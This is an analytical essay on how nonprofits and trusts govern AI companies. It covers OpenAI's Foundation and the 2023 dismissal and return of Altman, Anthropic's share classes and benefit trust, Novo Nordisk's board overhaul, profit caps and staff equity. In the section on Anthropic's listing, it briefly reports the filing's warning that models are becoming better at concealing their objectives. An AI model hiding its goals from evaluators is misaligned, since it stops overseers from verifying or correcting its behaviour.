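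Denmark's savings banks are a warning against letting a company's directors run the foundation that controls it. A 1988 law let the banks become companies controlled by foundations, but required the bank's directors to hold a majority on the foundation's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. The Danish parliament dropped the requirement in 2011 after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research.

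All of this concerns profit, which is fairly close to what the founder of a brewery or a hearing-aid maker wanted but is not the mission of a research charity. Hansmann and Thomsen built their index to measure how far a foundation's structure focuses its directors on the company's performance, especially its profitability. They scored a foundation higher if it had a general charitable purpose, because directors with good causes to support have a reason to want more profit.

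The OpenAI Foundation is in that position. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and every delayed product could leave it with less to give. More separation might make its directors better owners but also more reluctant to turn down revenue. Part of the Danish result probably does carry over, in that a separate board is less likely to take managers' word for things. The study did not measure whether such a board would then put the mission first.

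It also matters who chooses the foundation's directors. Most Danish foundation boards choose their own successors, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. A research hybrid could let a university or a learned society appoint a few directors, so that a board too close to the company could not keep filling every seat with its allies.

### Were OpenAI's terms good enough?

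In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed much weaker terms. The nonprofit would have given up control of the business, kept only the powers of a minority shareholder, and run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain considers the final terms a substantial improvement on that plan, and regards the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions as the most important change.

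The coalition still calls the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", because it also compares the new terms with the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019. Under that structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, not only those about safety, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen never to sell it. The nonprofit now has no special right to govern AGI beyond its safety approvals and its power over the board. The coalition believes that OpenAI started the business to pay for the mission and now pursues it for its own sake.

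OpenAI defends the new terms partly by pointing to the Foundation's wealth. It says the Foundation is positioned to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success, through its shares and a warrant that will bring it more if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI also argued in 2024 that investors would not supply enough capital without ordinary shares. These points reasonably answer the complaint that the charity received too little money, but they do little to answer the complaint about control, and the warrant could make that problem worse. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

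The coalition is right that the nonprofit lost legal power. It probably lost less power in practice, because under the old structure it could not sustain its most important decision, the dismissal of Altman, for even a week.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who there could say no when money and the mission conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

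| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
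| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The letters are a trap for anyone comparing the two companies: OpenAI's Class N carries control, while Anthropic's carries almost no votes.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no general vote on matters that go to shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. A Delaware company normally needs its board's approval to merge, so the directors the trustees choose could refuse to approve a merger. If those directors approved a merger the trustees opposed, the trustees could only try to replace them in time.

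The right to appoint most of a board may not give a trust a working majority. In early October 2026, before the listing, the trust could fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but one of the four was empty, as loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and if they had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie. The S-1 gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, which include empty ones, so trustees who want a working majority have to fill vacancies quickly.

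The founders' control is hard to remove. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new shares do not dilute their 50.1%, and that they keep it even if they give away nearly all their equity. Each has pledged to give away 80%. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so a serious split among the founders would let outside investors decide. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

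It is harder to establish who can change the trust itself. Under the original design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Morley and colleagues, who describe this as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". A trust with that clause keeps its powers only as long as no supermajority of shareholders votes to remove them.

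The company's charter is more reassuring. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which examines an earlier version of the charter, concludes that the Class T stock lasts until the trust chooses to convert it. loops found the same protection in the version in force just before the listing, and no clause that let shareholders override the trust. But the trust is governed by a separate agreement, which was not public at the time, and loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. A charity could make the same mistake by protecting its special share but neglecting the document that governs whoever holds it.

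Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had already reported that the employees' shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If he is right, outside investors can't easily remove the trust, but it is weakest when the founders and employees want the same profitable thing, which is when a company most needs an outsider to object.

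Investors have a fair reason to want a failsafe. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board for the brand. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several US states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

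An outside body, rather than the company's managers and staff, could have the power to remove the overseers. Denmark's foundation regulator can replace a board only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen note that low profits don't count. A court or another body with no stake in the company could have the same limited power over a private trust's trustees.

The trustees' expertise is also disputed. Anthropic intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a group for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So for now the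 trust may be more useful as a succession plan for the founders than as a check on them.

### A test for a control document

One way to test an agreement that gives a charity control of a company is to pick a decision that the company will want to make and the charity will want to stop, then work out how the agreement would apply to it. Suppose a medical charity controls a company that sells a test for early signs of dementia. Under the draft agreement, the charity appoints three of the five directors and can veto "any sale of the company". An insurer offers a large sum for an exclusive licence to the test, and would use the results to turn away applicants.

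1. **Would the charity find out in time?** Under the draft, managers tell the board about licences only after signing them. The charity needs notice beforehand.
2. **Which clause would stop the deal?** A licence is not a sale of the company, so the veto doesn't apply. The charity should list exclusive licences and large loans alongside sales.
3. **Who would have to object, and what would it cost them?** Two of the charity's three appointees are executives with shares in the company. They would be voting against their own bonuses.
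4. **What could the company do next?** It pays the charity's rent and lends it its only lawyer. Both could stop the week after a veto unless the agreement guarantees them.
5. **Who could change these answers later?** If the charity's board can waive its rights by a simple majority, and the same two executives sit on that board too, the company may need to persuade only one or two other people.

If the charity has time to fix only one of these before signing, it should probably replace the two executives. Independent directors can demand information and renegotiate a badly worded veto, but people who would lose money by using a veto are unlikely to use it, however well it is written.

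## What happens when a nonprofit board uses its power

OpenAI's directors used their strongest power over the business when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Three of the four who voted to dismiss him had no shares to lose. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the days that followed because many of those involved later testified about them in Musk's lawsuit.

### Five days at OpenAI

At the start of the month the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The nonprofit's board governed everything OpenAI did, so four members could remove the chief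 executive, and no investor could veto the decision.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

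*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed Sam Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman and said he would keep his job, but he left with Altman.

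Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had committed $13 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's dismissal and could not get a clear reason for it from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reported from Nadella's testimony. Nadella soon offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

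Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately.

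By Sunday evening Murati was texting with Altman about how to bring him back. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, leaving only D'Angelo.

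Altman's conditions included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to Musk's lawyer, whose questions to Altman appear in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The jury also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible directors. The nonprofit kept all its legal rights over the company, but most of the people who had tried to use them were gone, and Altman, whom they had tried to remove, had helped choose their replacements.

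### What the review found

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings:

- The board's public statement had described its reasons accurately.
- The cause was a loss of trust in Altman, rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.
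- The directors acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- They acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They thought the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and didn't expect it to destabilise the company.

The committee then expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board. This was a weaker vindication than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but very little conduct would *oblige* it to. OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't see how the investigating firm assessed particular accusations. Toner and McCauley responded that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, and that they had told the investigators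 so.

### What the trial added

In 2026 the former directors gave much the same account as before, in more detail. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). No single event had caused the dismissal. McCauley said the board had real doubts about whether it could believe what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised because she was used to the board being told little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

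Murati supported part of this account. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had at times deceived her. She called her complaints "completely management related". But she had wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

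Altman denied being dishonest, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of misunderstandings, criticised how the board handled his removal and called the episode an "incredible betrayal". The jury decided Musk's case on timing, so no court has ruled on whose account is right.

The most damaging testimony concerned the board's preparation. Sutskever had got most or all of the memo's screenshots from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo named people the directors might want to question, but he didn't know whether any director had done so. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

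One accusation in the memo was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. By 2025 Sutskever said that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and that in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman was for or against it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, assumed the accusation was true and told the jury that no board could accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

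The directors thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them if a product was too dangerous to sell, which is a serious problem for a board with a safety mission. This partly explains why they kept talking about safety even though WilmerHale found that the dismissal wasn't about product safety. As far as the evidence shows, they didn't think any particular product was too dangerous to sell. November 2023 is a poor example of a charity choosing its mission over revenue, because the directors were trying to protect their ability to make such choices later.

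### Why the legal power was not enough

A board can have the legal power to make a decision but lack the practical power to uphold it against opposition. OpenAI's directors had the legal power, but their opponents defeated them without going to court.

**Staff could leave together.** Engineers who move with 700 others can keep most of the colleagues and unfinished work they would lose by resigning alone. Signatories could also see from the letter how many others were willing to go. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. However, the signatures are weak evidence of what employees thought of Altman. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

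Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He had little need to, because his offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign realistic. Sutskever stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know what Microsoft was planning, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Microsoft also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let the company fail. Toner was right that a charity's mission can be worth more than its company, and a board that will never risk the company has little bargaining power against its managers. But Nadella testified that if OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology: "It all just doesn't disappear." Letting a company fail is a useful threat only if it would stop the work the charity objects to, and much of OpenAI's work would probably have continued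 at Microsoft, where no charity could have overseen it.

**Staff stood to lose money.** Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares. The sale would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left or the dispute had dragged on, so even a researcher who agreed with the board's reasons would have risked losing money by supporting it. Nobody can say how many people signed for this reason. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity, which was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

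The directors chose Murati as interim chief partly because her complaints had helped persuade them to remove Altman, but she did not support the decision. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would continue in the role. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that she wanted Altman to change, not to leave, and she may simply have meant it. Either way, the directors should have found out whether she would support the decision before they appointed her.

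**The board gave no real explanation.** On Sunday the directors repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had stopped them from supervising the company, again without giving an example. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. But employees had to choose a side within days, and Altman and Brockman offered a much simpler story. McCauley testified that the directors heard the two men were phoning staff and saying, "There's been an evil coup."

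### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Two years later the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that funds research among other things, removed most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, and the decision held. Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation controls the company through Novo Holdings, which owns just over a quarter of the capital, about the same proportion as the OpenAI Foundation owns of OpenAI, but has 77% of the votes.

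By 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost market share in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen steeply. The company replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, with Mike Doustdar. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer.

The foundation and the board both wanted new directors but disagreed about how many. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board had proposed adding a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity, whereas the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation held a majority of the votes, the board decided to call a shareholder meeting. The chairman, Helge Lund, his deputy and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. Fortune (2025) reported that this left five of the twelve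 directors, and quoted an observer with nearly 20 years' experience who couldn't recall such a large shake-up at once.

Some investors objected. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, abstained, and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the foundation's candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended abstaining. One candidate, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew shortly before the vote. None of this could change the result, because the foundation would have won by more than three to one even if every other shareholder had opposed it. Novo Nordisk (2025) confirmed in its report of the 14 November meeting that the seven directors had stepped down and that Sørensen was the new chairman.

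| | OpenAI, 2023 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was to go | The chief executive, and the chairman from the board | Seven of the company's twelve directors |
| Legal power | The nonprofit board's authority over all of OpenAI | 77% of shareholder votes |
| Warning | None for Altman, the staff or Microsoft | Talks with the company's board, then 24 days until the vote |
| Public reason | A lack of candour, without examples | A disagreement about how much of the board to replace |
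| Successor | An interim chief who soon worked to bring Altman back | A former chief executive of the company, ready to take the chair |
| What opponents could do | Move to Microsoft together | Vote against, abstain or sell their shares |
| Result | Altman returned after four days | The new board took over |

The foundation had an easier task than OpenAI's directors. It was replacing part-time directors, whom few employees would follow to another company, and a new chief executive was already in place. A drug company also keeps its patents and factories when employees leave, while an AI laboratory depends heavily on a few hundred researchers whom its competitors are eager to hire.

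The dispute was also mainly about business performance. Both the foundation and the investors who opposed it wanted the company to do better commercially, but the investors objected to how the foundation was using its control. The case is good evidence that a charity with about a quarter of the capital can remove a board that disagrees with it, but it doesn't show whether the foundation could have made the company give up a profitable drug if managers, staff and investors had all objected.

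Taking control also had a drawback, because Sørensen now chaired both the foundation and the company. In Hansmann and Thomsen's study of Danish firms, this kind of overlap was associated with lower profits. He seemed aware of the problem. BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that he gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, planned to stay at the company for only two to three years, and told investors that the arrangement was "not at all" the kind of governance the foundation wanted in future.

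### How a board should prepare

OpenAI's directors had a reason for secrecy. If they had questioned a dozen executives about Altman's honesty, he would have heard about it, and Sutskever thought Altman would then have stopped them. The staff letter suggests this fear was reasonable. But getting most of what the board lacked didn't require telling Altman anything.

Gathering evidence is the hardest part to do quietly. A board can make it easier by having outside lawyers review the chief executive every year, including confidential interviews with senior staff. Then nobody can tell a routine review from the start of a dismissal, and the directors don't have to depend on one executive's screenshots. The chief executive should also get a chance to answer the main accusations, even if only a day before the vote, because some of them may be wrong.

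Before voting to dismiss a chief executive, the directors should have a successor who has read the evidence and agreed to defend the decision in front of the staff. If nobody suitable will agree, that is a strong sign the dismissal will fail. The directors also need a public statement with two or three examples they can prove, and a lawyer should check it for defamation. On the day, a director should call the main investor before the news comes out, and the new chief executive should tell employees whether any planned share sale will go ahead. OpenAI's board could not have guaranteed the sale, but it could have said it wanted the sale to happen.

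The charity has to deal with its commercial partner much earlier, during negotiations. California law makes it very difficult to stop employees from changing jobs, so a partner's promise not to hire the charity's staff may offer little protection. It might be better to limit what the partner can do with the technology, for example by pausing its licence to new models if it hires a large share of the staff within a year of a change of leadership. Microsoft might well have refused such a term. A charity with several possible partners has a better chance of getting it, and one that can't get it should at least know that its partner will be able to take over the work.

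A board can also use smaller powers before it resorts to dismissing the chief executive. After Toner learned about ChatGPT from Twitter in November 2022, the directors could have required written notice of every major release and a record of its safety review. The rule would have kept them better informed if Altman had complied, and would have given them a reason to dismiss him that every employee could understand if he had ignored it.

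## Raising capital and paying staff

Two of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 were financial. The company depended on Microsoft, and its staff were about to sell shares. Any organisation of this kind that grows quickly will probably face similar pressures. A charity cannot sell shares in itself, so it has to offer a large investor a claim on its commercial arm's profits, a right of control, or a promise to restructure later. The claim on profits usually does the mission the least harm, because it gives the investor no power over decisions.

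AI companies need far more money than donors give. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new capital, about five times its annualised revenue at the time. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few research charities will need this much, but one that needs $5 million faces the same choice about what to offer in return.

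### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI first sought to attract investors in 2019 by offering them a limited share of its profits. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so in TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI capped its employees' returns too. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, leaving most of the money to the nonprofit.

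The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* therefore describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than as a "capped-profit company".

Later caps had to be much lower to have any effect. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). A 100-fold cap would have allowed those investors to collect up to $660 billion. Ignoring later share issues, OpenAI would have had to be worth about $15.7 trillion before the nonprofit received anything from the cap.

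Caps can also rise. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects press reports from 2023 that OpenAI's cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in TechCrunch's example would double in under four years and exceed $6 billion after ten. A charity that wants its cap to last should require someone other than its own board, such as the attorney general, to approve any increase.

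Even a fixed cap on returns does little to make investors patient. Until their returns reach the cap, they gain from extra profit just as ordinary shareholders do, so they have the same reason to push for growth. The cap mattered for the extreme case OpenAI had in mind, in which AGI earned more than any company had before.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would lift the cap on investors' returns. *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), a column in Advisor Perspectives, argued that OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit mission twice, first by adopting the cap and then by lifting it. Lifting the cap was the more serious move, because the cap had left the largest possible gains with the charity.

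### Money with conditions

Some investors want more than profit. When Apple and Nvidia were reportedly considering an investment in OpenAI, Fortune (2024) suggested that their near-term motive was probably to stay close to OpenAI and secure access to its technology. Such investors may accept a low cap on their returns, but giving them access can be worse for the mission than giving them a large claim on profits. The OpenAI board's threat to let the company fail was so weak because Microsoft had access to its technology.

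An early investor's rights can also limit later fundraising. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft restricted its ability to raise capital until the two companies agreed new terms in October 2025. Under those terms, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. It kept its access to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

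OpenAI negotiated its restructuring while still waiting for much of its next investment. An investor who pays in stages has influence until the last payment, whatever the contract requires. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. Fortune (2025) reported that $10 billion was available immediately, three quarters of it from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and that the other $30 billion was due by the end of the year.

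In 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History* identifies the milestone as artificial general intelligence.

Neither condition obliges OpenAI's directors to do anything, but a director who wants to delay a listing for safety reasons now has to justify postponing $35 billion. Even so, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, so the condition was not decisive, at least for a year.

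The AGI condition is stranger because it rewards OpenAI for reaching a particular scientific conclusion. OpenAI already had one such reward. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that Microsoft will reportedly receive about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. A charity that accepts such a condition should insist on a similar independent panel and help choose its members.

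The consequences of failing to meet a condition also matter. Suppose a charity's company takes $20 million and promises to repay it unless the charity gives up control within two years. If the company has spent $15 million after 18 months, the charity's board can still legally refuse, but refusing would probably bankrupt the company. If the investor had instead promised a second payment of $10 million on the same condition, refusing would leave the company short of money but without a debt it couldn't pay. A charity that has to accept a condition should try to get the second kind.

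### What dilution does to a charity's stake

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners hold a smaller fraction of it, which is called dilution. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 was "post-money", meaning it included the $122 billion of new investment. If all of that money bought new shares, the new investors got 14.3% of the company (122/852) and the existing owners kept 85.7%, so a 26% stake fell to about 22.3%.

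The Foundation's actual stake may be higher. OpenAI's figure of 26% is for the stake at the closing of the recapitalisation in October 2025. OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", so it may not have received all the money. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the same calculation gives 23.2%. Shares issued to staff would reduce either figure.

The table below shows how dilution affects the Foundation's profits and control. The last column uses the rule that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director. It assumes that each ordinary share has one vote and that the Foundation votes against removal.

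| Stage | Foundation's share of profit | Directors it appoints | Other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | All | 90% |
| March 2026 round without Amazon's conditional money | 23.2% | All | 87% |
| March 2026 round in full | 22.3% | All | 86% |
| Five rounds that each sell 14.3% | 12.0% | All | 76% |

The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint the whole board at every stage, but its directors slowly become easier to remove.

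Dilution does not necessarily make a charity poorer. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalisation, while 22.3% of $852 billion is about $190 billion. The charity loses money only if the company sells new shares for less than they are worth. Other owners are diluted too. Microsoft's stake was about 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds, The American Bazaar reports, and 27% after the recapitalisation.

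A smaller stake also means the Foundation would lose less money by blocking a product. If the product would have added $100 billion to the company's value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion with a 26% stake but $12 billion with a 12% stake. The other shareholders would lose the rest, so they would have more reason to fight the decision if the Foundation's stake were smaller.

The OpenAI Foundation cannot easily spend its wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of it exists only on paper. Of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the end of 2025, $26.8 billion was only rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). To raise the $25 billion it has promised for health and AI resilience, it would have had to sell nearly a fifth of its original stake at the October 2025 price. A stock-market listing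 would make its shares much easier to sell, so the charity has its own reason to want one.

### Paying staff in shares

Researchers who own shares gain when the company grows, even if they joined for the mission. OpenAI tried to deal with this in 2019 by having employees sign agreements that put its charter first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The agreements gave OpenAI a legal defence if an employee lost money because of a decision made for the mission. They did not make such a loss easier to accept, and in November 2023 nearly all the staff sided against the board.

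The amounts can change quickly. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion after its May 2026 funding round. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the first valuation would have had about $5 million at the second, less some dilution. Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to spend it on malaria nets still has a strong reason to want the share price to rise.

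Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. They probably depend on the company most just before a sale, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman at such a time. An employee who has already sold some shares can more easily object or resign. Small sales on fixed dates are therefore safer for a hybrid than a large one every few years, because less depends on each sale.

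The simplest alternative is to pay in cash, but it is expensive. Suppose a charity wants to hire 50 researchers, and rival companies offer each a $400,000 salary plus $1 million a year in shares. Matching the shares in cash would cost $50 million a year. OpenAI's early cash donations of $137 million would have covered less than three years of this. US charities also generally owe a 21% tax on any part of an employee's pay above $1 million.

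If the charity offers only a salary, it will attract people who care a great deal about its work, but fewer of them, and some will leave when they have children or get a better offer. I expect paying only a salary to work for a small institute that studies AI models and to fail for a laboratory that trains the largest ones.

A cheaper compromise is to change only how the company pays the people who judge safety. If five of the 50 researchers decide whether products are safe to release, the company could pay those five in cash, or in a fund that holds other companies' shares, at an extra cost of $5 million a year. The other 45 would still gain from the company's growth, but they would not decide whether to delay a product.

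### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November offering on Nasdaq, for about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares that carry almost no votes.

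Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Even if they did, Anthropic still found plenty of buyers, and the banks managing the offering exercised their full option to buy 147 million additional shares.

**Disclosure.** A company that wants to list its shares must publish far more than the report Delaware requires from a PBC every two years. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing concern risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

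Nolan thought Anthropic's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to list, while Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down. Nolan was probably comparing the warnings with those of other companies selling shares, and Mowshowitz with the chief executive's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus to cover them. This is a fair criticism of relying on securities law for public oversight. The law requires a company to tell investors what could affect their investment. Disclosures may therefore omit harm to other people that never costs the company money.

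Shareholders can sue a PBC for failing to balance its duties much more easily once it is listed. While a PBC is private, plaintiffs need a 2% stake, which was worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. After a listing, they need only $2 million of stock, which was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Shareholders who think Anthropic neglects safety can use this rule as easily as those who think it neglects profit.

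Either group would probably lose, because the law gives directors so much freedom in balancing their duties. A suit over misleading statements is a more serious threat. If an accident with a model lowered the share price, shareholders could claim that the company had known about the danger and understated it. This gives managers a reason to disclose risks, but it may also make them more careful about what they put in internal safety reports.

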